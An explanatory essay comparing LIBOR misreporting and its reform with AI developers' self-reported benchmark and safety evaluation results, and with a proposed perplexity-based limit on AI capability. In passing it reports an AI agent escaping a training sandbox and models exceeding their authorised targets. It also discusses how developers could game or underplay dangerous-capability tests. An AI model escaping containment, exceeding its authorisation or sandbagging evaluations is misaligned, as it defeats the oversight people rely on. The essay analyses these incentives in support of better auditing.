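# Self-reported AI evaluation results and the lessons of LIBOR reform

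## How LIBOR was set, and how AI developers report evaluation results

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a family of daily interest rates based on large banks' reports of what it would cost each of them to borrow. It was a financial benchmark, a published rate or price that contracts refer to, and at its peak it was the most widely used interest rate in the world. From 2008 onwards, it emerged that some banks had been misreporting these costs. Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR, then spent seven years closing it down. The last rates were published on 30 September 2024.

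Companies that develop AI models also report on themselves, publishing evaluation results with each new model. These are scores and findings about what the model can do and how safe it is. The developer usually runs most of the tests, chooses the conditions and decides what to publish. In both cases the submitter, the party that reports the figure, knows more about it than anyone else and has something to gain from it, so the bank reforms are worth studying for anyone who wants more reliable AI scores. The comparison is limited, because LIBOR pooled many banks' reports into one rate that people outside the banks used, whereas an AI score describes only the developer's own model.

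### The question each bank answered

Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, trace LIBOR to 1969, when a group of London banks led by Manufacturers Hanover introduced it to attract international borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. By 1984 it was an official rate of the British Bankers' Association (BBA), the trade association of banks operating in London. American banks had commonly based variable loan rates on a "prime rate" that each bank set for itself, so careful borrowers had to shop around. With LIBOR, a borrower and lender could agree on two percentage points above the six-month rate, for example, and neither controlled that rate, although the lender might be one of the reporting banks. Traders also based derivatives on LIBOR. In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays LIBOR. By the time of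 HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to LIBOR.

*R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (Leggatt, 2025), the UK Supreme Court judgment that overturned two traders' convictions for rate manipulation, describes how LIBOR was set between 2006 and 2010. For each currency, the British Bankers' Association chose a panel of at least eight banks, and sixteen for major currencies such as the dollar, sterling and the yen. It chose banks based on their reputation, activity in the London market and expertise in the currency. Between 11:00 and 11:10 each morning, every panel bank submitted a figure for each borrowing period, or "tenor", from overnight to twelve months. The figure had to be the rate at which the bank "could borrow funds" if it asked for and accepted offers from other banks "in reasonable market size, just prior to 1100" London time.

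A bank submitted the rate at which it could borrow, so it did not need to have borrowed anything that morning, or even that month. Its staff might look at the bank's own recent loans, at prices in neighbouring markets, or at what brokers expected. If nobody was offering money for the relevant period, the BBA instructed the bank in its terms of reference to use its market knowledge. Each submission was therefore an opinion about a hypothetical loan, and several different figures could be reasonable on any given day.

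Thomson Reuters, acting as the BBA's agent, ranked the sixteen submissions, discarded the highest four and the lowest four, and took the mean of the remaining eight. That mean was the day's fixing for the currency and tenor. With ten currencies and fifteen tenors, the BBA published 150 rates a day.

In November 2005, Deutsche Bank's submitter was inclined to report 4.29% for one-month dollar LIBOR but reported 4.295% at a trader's request. That figure was among the middle eight submissions, and the other seven were all 4.29%. The average of the eight was 4.290625%, and the published rate was 4.29063%. One bank's change of half a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point) therefore moved the rate for everyone by a sixteenth of a basis point.

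Discarding the extremes limited this sort of influence without removing it. Suppose a bank whose honest figure would fall in the middle eight submits an absurdly high one instead. The calculation drops that figure, but the lowest of the four figures previously cut from the top takes its place in the middle eight. The average still rises, though by less than the bank's exaggeration.

The BBA defined LIBOR, chose the panels of banks and oversaw the resulting rate, while also representing those banks' interests. It published each bank's submission, which let outsiders read the figure as a sign of that bank's health. Neither submitting to LIBOR nor running it was a regulated activity under UK law.

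### From the 2008 press reports to the last fixing

In the spring of 2008, newspapers reported that banks were manipulating their submissions, some to look creditworthy and some to make their traders' positions profitable. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. In late June 2012, the authorities announced findings against Barclays, and the British government asked Martin Wheatley, managing director of the Financial Services Authority, to review LIBOR. He reported in September.

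Wheatley considered replacing LIBOR and decided against it. A quick switch, he concluded, risked financial instability and mass litigation between the holders of existing contracts, and in any case the scandal had caused no noticeable fall in LIBOR's use. HM Treasury published his alternative, a ten-point plan of repair:

1. Bring both submitting and administering under statutory regulation, with approval of the individuals involved and with civil and criminal enforcement.
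2. Transfer LIBOR from the BBA to a new administrator (the body that sets the method, collects the data, and computes and publishes the figure), chosen by tender.
3. Oblige that administrator to scrutinise submissions, publish statistics on them and review periodically whether LIBOR still meets the market's needs.
4. Have banks start at once to corroborate their submissions with data on actual transactions.
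5. Introduce a code of conduct for submitters, covering the use of transaction data, internal controls, record keeping and regular external audit.
6. Stop publishing LIBOR for currencies and tenors with too little trading to check submissions against.
7. Publish each bank's submissions only after three months, so that they are less useful to a manipulator and less telling about the bank's credit.
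8. Encourage more banks to take part, and if necessary compel them.
9. Encourage users to ask whether LIBOR suits their contracts, and whether those contracts provide for a day when nobody publishes it.
10. Work with other countries on the long-term future of LIBOR and on principles for financial benchmarks generally.

Most of the plan concerns the conduct of banks and the administrator. Points 4 to 6 are also meant to tie the rate to real transactions, and point 9 is a precaution in case the others fail.

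The new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began regulating LIBOR in April 2013, and in 2014 ICE Benchmark Administration, part of the exchange group Intercontinental Exchange, took over running it from the BBA. Bailey (2017), then the FCA's chief executive, praised the improvement in governance in his speech *The future of LIBOR*, but explained that banks now did too little of the relevant borrowing for anyone to measure it well. The FCA had asked the panel banks to keep submitting voluntarily until the end of 2021. After that it would neither persuade nor compel them, and users could not count on LIBOR's survival.

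The dollar rates continued past that date, and the last bank panel, for the US dollar, ended on 30 June 2023, according to FISD's *FCA Update*. Three dollar tenors then continued in "synthetic" form, which meant the FCA required the administrator to publish a rate without bank submissions. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* describes the calculation as a market rate based on overnight lending against US government debt, plus a fixed margin. The last synthetic sterling rate was due to stop on 28 March 2024, as FX News Group's *FCA issues final message before 3-month synthetic sterling LIBOR setting cessation* (2024) reported. The three dollar rates followed on 30 September. Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) records that all 35 remaining combinations of currency and tenor had then permanently ceased.

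### How a developer produces an AI score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The developer runs its model on the tasks, a program or a grader marks the answers, and the score is the share marked correct. Unlike a LIBOR submission, the score is based on observed results, but it depends heavily on choices the developer makes during the evaluation.

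A system card is the long technical document that a developer issues with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long and is a good example of how developers report evaluation results.

A developer first has to decide which version of the model to test. Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training, and they keep variants, such as one without any safeguards. Anthropic used the final snapshots unless it noted otherwise. Fable and Mythos share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users. The difference in safeguards alone changes scores. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) notes a 5.1-point gap between the two on Terminal-Bench,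 a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Fable scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards activated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outside testers may see yet another version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, contributed a summary to the system card for the successor, Mythos 5.2. The observations in that summary date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch on 9 November, and are about a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

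Results also depend on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the model works on the tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, Anthropic let the model search the web and therefore needed a blocklist, which it prints in an appendix. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an older model. Neither percentage means much without the time taken. Elicitation is the effort a developer puts into bringing out a model's best performance, with better prompts, more tools or more time, and two developers seldom put in the same amount.

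The number of attempts can matter more than either. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, which researchers write as "pass@1", it will score about 50%. If the developer allows four attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If all four have to succeed, its expected score is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

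A model's rank can even depend on how testers treat the questions it refuses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could pass a suspicious request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combined score over ten tests, and put Fable 5 first with 64.9. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compared several outside tests. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the older model's answers, but its standing dropped significantly when they scored a refusal as a failure or measured the two models separately.

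### Launch posts and system cards

One of the two main places where developers publish these numbers is the launch post, a web page written for customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises "a new standard for professional work" and uses the scores to support that claim. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats the main scores. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.2 points above OpenAI's previous model at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also noted that the leaderboard result for Fable 5.2 excludes nine tasks that a stand-in model had answered. The two companies' percentages may therefore be based on different sets of tasks, which a reader who sees only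 "5.5 points ahead" can't tell.

Such mismatches are common because developers rarely run their own tests on rivals' models. Anthropic states that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. A single row in a comparison table can therefore include results from several harnesses.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results on 5,816 models and 635 AI benchmarks to measure how much of this background is public. In one of their examples, the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller set, MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had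 both reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. The audit draws on structured records, so it may have missed settings that appear only in the footnotes of system cards, and may therefore understate how much developers disclose. Even so, footnotes are not much help to someone comparing hundreds of models.

System cards give more detail than launch posts and report a different mix of results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, has chapters of safety results on biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, the model's capacity to improve AI itself, and safeguards. The capability results in a launch post measure how well the model does something customers want, so higher is better. For safety results, the better direction depends on the test. Some tests measure how often a model misbehaves, so lower is better.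 In its *GPT-6 Astra* post, for instance, OpenAI reported results from its own test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An older model without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Other tests measure dangerous abilities. A high score on these shows greater capability, but it can oblige the developer to add safeguards before release.

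Many safety results also end in a verdict rather than a number, and here AI developers come closest to the old LIBOR panel banks, which looked at various prices and then formed an opinion. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It described that judgement as somewhat uncertain. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are respectable reasons, but an outsider cannot find out whether Anthropic would have been as sceptical of a comfortably low score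 from the same test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that, in the next system card in the series, Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on biological risk without making clear what number would have crossed its threshold.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. Such cards also include outside work, but on terms the developer sets. METR drafted its own summary for the Mythos 5.2 card, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it.

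### One report among many, or one report alone

An AI score is comparable to a single bank's submission. AI has no equivalent of the LIBOR fixing, because nobody collects sixteen estimates of a model's ability, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Artificial Analysis does average scores, but across ten tests of the same model, which reduces the effect of each test's peculiarities but not of the model's configuration.

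False reports therefore cause harm in different ways. A bank that moved LIBOR changed what other people paid each other on loans and swaps that didn't involve the bank. An inflated AI score misleads people judging that model, and perhaps those comparing rivals with it. However, a false LIBOR submission was averaged with seven others, which reduced its effect, while readers of an inflated AI score see the full exaggeration.

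### Three tests of whether a reform worked

People who call the LIBOR reforms a success or a failure are often judging them by different standards. One is whether submitters misreport less than before. Another is whether the figure represents what it is supposed to measure, since an honest person can measure the wrong thing. A third is whether the people who depend on the figure can keep using it, or move to another without serious loss.

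The reforms of LIBOR's last decade may have improved banks' conduct, but even well-behaved banks could not measure a market in which hardly anyone was trading. By 2017, Bailey reported a "step change" in the governance of submissions and said that he neither suspected further wrongdoing nor had evidence of it. He was a regulator describing his own regime, and an absence of suspicion is weak evidence, but the reforms had at least not visibly failed to improve conduct. In the same speech, he asked how "even the best run benchmark" could measure a market with so little trading.

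Synthetic LIBOR shows even more clearly that a figure can resist manipulation and be useful without being accurate. Banks submitted nothing, so they could not misreport. For a time, it also gave holders of old contracts a number with which to calculate their payments. But the FCA, in an announcement carried by FX News Group, described the synthetic rates as "permanently unrepresentative" of the markets that LIBOR had once measured.

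The same three tests apply to AI scores, and a score can again pass one and fail another. Anthropic may report the Terminal-Bench result for Mythos 5.1 honestly, and the result will still overstate what the public gets from Fable 5.1. Continuity is harder to maintain than it was in banking, because models improve until they score near the maximum. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills. Scores this high leave almost no room to measure further improvement, so test makers release harder versions, and scores on those can't be compared with older ones. A rule that froze the tasks and the harness would preserve the comparison, but the test would measure less and less of what people use the models for.

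## Why submitters shade their reports

Shading means reporting a figure that differs from one's best estimate in order to benefit from the difference. Honest mistakes and unusual figures that the submitter believes are not shading. The LIBOR banks had two reasons to shade. They held contracts whose value rose or fell with the published rate, so their traders wanted to move that rate. The banks also wanted their own submissions to look low, because outsiders read a high one as a sign that the bank was in trouble. People in the market called this second practice lowballing.

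Different people inside the banks acted on each motive, and a reform that weakened one motive could strengthen the other. The motive for lowballing is much closer than the other to what tempts an AI developer.

### Profit from moving the fixing

Deutsche Bank's submission of November 2005 shows what a tiny movement could be worth. By reporting 4.295% instead of 4.29% for one-month dollar LIBOR, the bank raised the fixing by 0.000625 of a percentage point. Leggatt describes the emails behind it. A supervisor of derivatives traders in New York told the submitter in London that he would prefer a higher rate, because his traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on notional sums of about $15 billion. The submitter obliged and wrote back, "we went in 295 for u". (Whether such a submission was false in law is a separate question, on which English and American courts came to disagree.)

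A change of 0.000625 of a percentage point on $15 billion comes to $93,750 a year. The contracts paid one month's interest, so Deutsche Bank gained a twelfth of that, or about $7,800. A full basis point would have been worth $125,000. The parties on the other side of the contracts lost whatever the bank gained.

For a large bank, $7,800 is a trivial sum, but the favour took only an email, and the traders could ask for another at a later fixing. LIBOR's popularity made it more useful but also increased the incentive to manipulate it. Duffie and Stein explain that so many people traded LIBOR derivatives that a trader could easily build up an enormous position, on which even a one-basis-point distortion would bring a significant profit.

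The direction of this kind of shading depended on what the traders held. In February 2006, a Barclays trader asked the bank's submitter for a high one-month rate and, if possible, a low three-month rate. An outsider watching the submissions would have seen no steady bias. Youle (2014) notes in *Essays on Libor Manipulation* that the requests at Barclays seem to have started with individual traders, with no evidence that senior managers approved them.

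### Why dropping the extreme submissions did not stop it

A submission too extreme to count could still move the fixing. Suppose the sixteen banks' honest submissions are 4.21%, 4.22% and so on up to 4.36%. The middle eight run from 4.25% to 4.32%, and their average is 4.285%. If the bank at 4.25% submits 4.50% instead, the 4.33% submission moves into the middle eight. The average rises to 4.295%, an increase of one basis point, which is worth $125,000 to a trader with Deutsche Bank's position.

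The bank would have done just as well by submitting 4.33%. A higher figure doesn't move the fixing any further and only attracts attention. Dropping the extremes therefore limits how far one bank can move the fixing, but even a limited move can be worthwhile. A bank whose honest figure would have been dropped can move the fixing just as far. If the bank at 4.21% submits 4.33%, the fixing again rises by one basis point. Two banks acting together can move it further. If those at 4.25% and 4.26% both submit 4.50%, it rises by two basis points.

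Traders understood this. Youle quotes a November 2005 message in which a senior Barclays trader in New York insisted that the bank get "kicked out" of the next day's fixings, meaning that it should deliberately submit a figure outside the middle eight. Leggatt explains that traders could also influence other banks' submissions through brokers, because submitters often relied on brokers' opinions when choosing their figures.

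### Lowballing

Against lowballing, dropping the extremes was no protection at all, because the BBA published even the submissions that did not count towards the average.

On 3 September 2007, as the financial crisis was beginning, Barclays' submissions in three dollar tenors were six to nine basis points above the next highest bank's. A Bloomberg columnist asked that day what the money markets knew about Barclays. According to Youle, who draws on the American regulator's findings, senior managers then told the submitters to keep their heads below the parapet. On 29 November the submitters believed 5.50% was the right figure for one tenor. Their supervisor warned that this would put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks, and the group settled on 5.30%, the same level as another bank.

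The managers also believed that the other banks were submitting unrealistically low rates. One of them telephoned the BBA that day to say that the panel banks, including Barclays, were doing so because none of them dared to stand out. If he was right, an honest bank would have looked weaker than it was because its rivals were understating their rates. A developer that reports results from one attempt per task has the same problem when its rivals allow four.

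Unlike the traders' shading, lowballing pushed submissions in only one direction, came on orders from senior managers, and could benefit the bank even if the fixing did not move. Youle points out that a bank could also excuse it by claiming to protect financial stability. Nobody could offer that excuse for a trader's request, because any profit came at another party's expense.

### A formula for the size of the temptation

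A simplified formula covers both motives. Let P be what the submitter gains for each unit by which the published figure moves, w the weight of its report in that figure, and d the amount by which it shades. The gain from shading is then P·w·d. Shading also brings a risk of discovery and punishment, and a large deviation is much easier to spot than a small one, so let the cost be c·d². The submitter chooses d to make P·w·d − c·d² as large as possible. One more unit of shading brings in P·w and adds about 2c·d to the cost, so it pays to go on until the two are equal:

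d = P·w/(2c)

Youle uses a payoff of this form to analyse the traders' motive. In his version, w is one eighth of the probability that the bank's submission lands in the middle eight, so w can't exceed one eighth.

In Deutsche Bank's case, P was $125,000 per basis point of the fixing, w was one eighth and d was half a basis point. If half a basis point was the best choice, c must have been $15,625 and the risk of being caught felt like a cost of about $3,900, half the gain. At five basis points, the same c would give a cost of about $390,000, against a gain of at most $78,000. Nobody at the bank did this calculation, and the submitter may have been doing a colleague a favour. But the calculation shows why shading for trading profit would tend to be small and frequent.

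The formula leaves out conscience and any fixed penalty for breaking the rule at all. Because the penalty in the formula grows with the square of d, a very small amount of shading carries almost none, so the best d is never quite zero, however severe the punishment. A submitter who minds lying, or who would lose their job over any proven request, may not shade at all.

Within these limits, we can sort the reforms by which term of the formula they change. If users move their contracts to other rates, P falls. A larger panel lowers w, and HM Treasury's report on LIBOR recommended wide participation partly for that reason. Audits, record keeping and criminal penalties raise c. EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro, had a panel of as many as 48 banks and excluded the top and bottom 15% of submissions, so a bank's weight was about one thirty-fourth. Even so, Youle reports that investigators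 found many attempts by Barclays to influence EURIBOR submissions too, and argues that several banks must have taken part, since one bank could hardly move such a rate alone.

In lowballing, what matters is the bank's own submission, in which its weight, w, is 1. If P and c stay the same, raising w from one eighth to 1 makes the best amount of shading, d, eight times as large. The distortion readers see, w·d, becomes 64 times as large. Barclays shaded by 20 basis points in November 2007, and Deutsche Bank by half a basis point in November 2005. P and c surely differed too, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is in the expected direction.

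An AI developer's weight in its own score, w, is also 1. It falls only if readers have a figure besides the developer's, and Reuel and colleagues found that they seldom do. If an outsider runs the same benchmark and readers average the two results, w drops to one half, the amount of shading that is best for the developer halves, and the distortion in the average falls to a quarter of what it was. Independent tests would therefore help even if readers trusted them no more than they trust the developer.

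### Which way the incentives point in AI

Developers profit from reporting higher scores on ordinary capability evaluations. Customers choose between models partly on these scores, which is why developers put them in launch posts. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, observe that the scores also appear in press releases and regulatory filings and determine how people rank competing systems. They treat a score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and random error, and they count strategic optimisation for the test as one source of the bias. In their formula, a more valid benchmark reduces the random error but not the bias. They argue from incentives and do not measure how far any developer has acted on them. Developers' use of scores in marketing is strong evidence that they profit from high ones, but evidence that they shade their reports has to come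 from elsewhere. Funding and prestige are plausible further rewards, though harder to document.

Tests of dangerous abilities are different because a high result can trigger safeguards, restrictions or delays, all of which cost money. Safeguards can also lower a model's ordinary scores, as they did for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that found less danger would avoid such costs.

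A developer could also find less danger without reporting any false numbers. A tester who gives the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or a clumsy prompt will get a lower score, and outsiders can rarely tell poor elicitation from poor ability. In the formula, c is low. One possible check is to compare the effort behind the two kinds of result. If a developer gives its model hours and a full set of tools on a coding test, but a few minutes and no tools on a biological weapons test, it should be able to explain the difference.

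The evidence that developers shade their reports is weaker than the evidence that they have a motive to. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) covered a letter from current and former staff of the two companies. Their complaint deserves weight because they were insiders, but it alleged a lack of openness in general and is now more than two years old. OpenAI's pause is evidence against shading, since the company accepted a setback and then publicised it.

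For safety results, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions, developers want the model to look well behaved. OpenAI put one such result in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, so safety has evidently become a selling point. Again, this is good evidence that developers have a motive to shade their results, but weak evidence that they do so. Developers sometimes publish safety findings that embarrass them. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a December 2026 essay that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents. The admission also supported his argument that more of this kind of training would be risky, so it was not wholly against his interest.

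Developers may also gain by making their models sound dangerous. A model described as too powerful for general release may seem worth paying for, and alarming findings may encourage rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. If so, P for a dangerous-capability result has two parts with opposite signs, and nobody can say in general which is larger.

Prestige probably rises steadily with the score, whereas the cost of safeguards arrives all at once when the result crosses a threshold. A developer that cared only about money would want to come as close to the threshold as possible without crossing it. Similarly, in Youle's model of LIBOR, manipulating banks bunch at the edge of the middle eight because going further brings no gain. If developers shade in this way, their results should cluster just under their own thresholds. Outsiders can't look for such a cluster unless developers state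 the thresholds as numbers, and Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not done so for biological risk.

### A proposed limit that would reverse the incentive

A recent proposal shows how quickly the profitable direction for shading reports can change. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable the most advanced AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

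Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model typically gives a probability of one tenth to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 10. If it gives one fifth, its perplexity is 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for success.

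Developers are now proud of a low perplexity and may be tempted to exaggerate their progress, but they also have a reason to keep the figure private. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) quotes Pachocki's acknowledgment that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Under a perplexity limit, a developer close to the line would be tempted to hide its progress by reporting a higher perplexity, because a high figure would leave it free to continue.

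Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but he listed three drawbacks to a limit based on loss, one of which is that a developer can game it. As 凤凰网 summarises the argument, changes to the training method can make the loss worse without making the model weaker, so a developer could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. In the formula, w is 1 and c is close to zero, and the best d grows without bound. In practice, a developer would stop once it was safely within the limit.

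Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. It could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary writing would be infinite. An inspector would notice that at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Some changes would also be hard to classify, because a company might have good reasons to alter the way it splits text into pieces or to train the model to predict several words at a time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover conclude that the limit would need either good faith from companies or technically skilled auditors who could read the training code and data. They still support it, because they regard a concrete number as harder to game than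 a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they expect that people would notice gross cheating and amend the standard.

Kaplan's other objections concern what perplexity measures, and they would hold even if every developer reported honestly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and nearly all of that improvement came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers would respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

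Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

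Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, and a reader could suspect him of attacking a measure that suits OpenAI. But his point about gaming does not depend on trusting him, since Larsen and colleagues made much the same argument two days earlier while supporting the proposal. His own alternative would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If those results also triggered limits, developers would have reason to shade them too, and could easily do so by making only a weak effort to draw out a model's abilities. Kaplan seems to have seen this, because Faisal reports that he also wants outside auditors working inside the companies.

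### Why delayed publication does not carry over

To directly address the lowballing motive, Wheatley proposed waiting three months before publishing individual submissions. The BBA had published them every day so that the public could hold banks to account. In his review, published by HM Treasury, Wheatley concluded that daily publication did more harm than good, partly because a would-be manipulator could use the previous day's figures to estimate how far a given submission would move the rate. Under his plan, the administrator and the regulator would still see every submission immediately, so they could keep looking for suspicious ones.

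If each bank's figure were published three months late, it would be old news about the bank's health, and P for the reputation motive would shrink. But Youle warns that a related proposal, to make submissions anonymous, could worsen trading-driven shading because it would reduce the chance of detection. The Wall Street Journal raised the alarm in 2008 by comparing banks' submissions with the price of insurance against their default, and outsiders can't make that comparison without the individual figures. A delay is a reasonable compromise because outsiders could still make the comparison once the figures were published.

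The reform was possible because hardly any LIBOR user needed the individual submissions. Borrowers and traders needed the average, which still came out every day. With AI scores, there is no average to publish in the meantime. A customer choosing between two models wants each developer's result before buying. Three months is also a long time in this market. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after the system card for Mythos 5.1, so a delayed score would have described a model that already had a successor.

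Results on dangerous abilities are a partial exception, because most customers don't need them to choose a product. A developer could report them to a regulator immediately and publish them later, which would remove much of the temptation to advertise danger. The developer would still be tempted to understate the danger, because the same regulator would decide whether to impose limits.

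## The difference between a false report and a favourable one

Suppose a developer's model answers 700 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, but the developer wants to advertise 74%. It could publish 74% anyway, which would be false. It could rerun the test with a longer time limit, get 74% and publish that, which would be true but based on a favourable, perhaps defensible, choice. It could test ten versions of the model and publish only the score of the one that reached 74%. This is selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable results from a larger set of true ones. Or it could train the model on thousands of questions written to resemble those in the test. The model might then score 74% on a test run once and reported accurately, but the score would exaggerate how well it handles other questions.

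The LIBOR banks had little use for the last two methods. Each bank had to report one figure for every tenor on every business day, so it couldn't withhold an unflattering one, and it couldn't easily lower its borrowing costs just for the survey. The English courts spent more than a decade on the other two methods, trying to decide when a favourable choice of rate became a false one.

### Why a trader's motive did not make a rate false

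In August 2015 a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then Citigroup, of conspiracy to defraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, received four years in 2019 for the same offence in connection with EURIBOR. Neither man denied trying to influence submissions. Both said they had only wanted submitters to pick a helpful figure from several honest ones. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned both convictions. Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, argued in essence as follows:

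1. The LIBOR question asked at what rate a bank could borrow. The bank had usually neither sought nor received an offer, so its answer was an opinion.
2. By sending in a figure, a submitter stated that it was his or her own opinion of that rate.
3. Such a statement is false if the submitter does not hold the opinion.
4. A submitter could honestly regard several figures as equally good estimates.
5. The reason for choosing one of them, even a selfish reason, does not settle whether the submitter believes it.
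6. What a person believed is a question of fact, and in a criminal trial the jury decides questions of fact.

The judge at Hayes's trial had contradicted the fifth step. He told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission was not genuine if the submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, even if he would have chosen the same figure anyway. Hayes admitted asking for helpful rates, so the jury had little left to decide except whether he had been dishonest. Leggatt gives the counterexample of a submitter who considers what would suit the bank's traders but still submits his own best estimate of 2.53%, so it is hard to see how the submission is false.

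The Court of Appeal had disputed the fourth step in 2024. It reasoned that a bank with offers ranging from 2.50% to 2.53% would take the cheapest, so 2.50% was the only right answer. Leggatt agreed about a bank that had such offers, but submitters seldom had any. A submitter who thinks the bank would have had to pay between 2.50% and 2.53% has no reason to report the bottom of the range, and doing so would be "irrational optimism". Hayes had told investigators much the same. He said he asked for "high" or "low" and very rarely for a specific rate, and he accepted that asking for an absurd rate, such as 4%, would have been wrong.

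The judgment did not clear Hayes of lying. Leggatt found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him, much of it from Hayes's own interviews. A trader's request for a high rate is evidence that the submitter did not believe the figure that followed, but it isn't proof. Leggatt also accepted that the BBA's definition did not allow banks to consider their trading positions, so a submitter could break the BBA's rules with a figure that was not false.

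### The American test

The Second Circuit, the US federal appeals court that covers New York, had taken a different approach in *USA v. Connolly* (2022). It reversed the convictions of Matthew Connolly, who had sent the Deutsche Bank request of November 2005, and his colleague Gavin Black.

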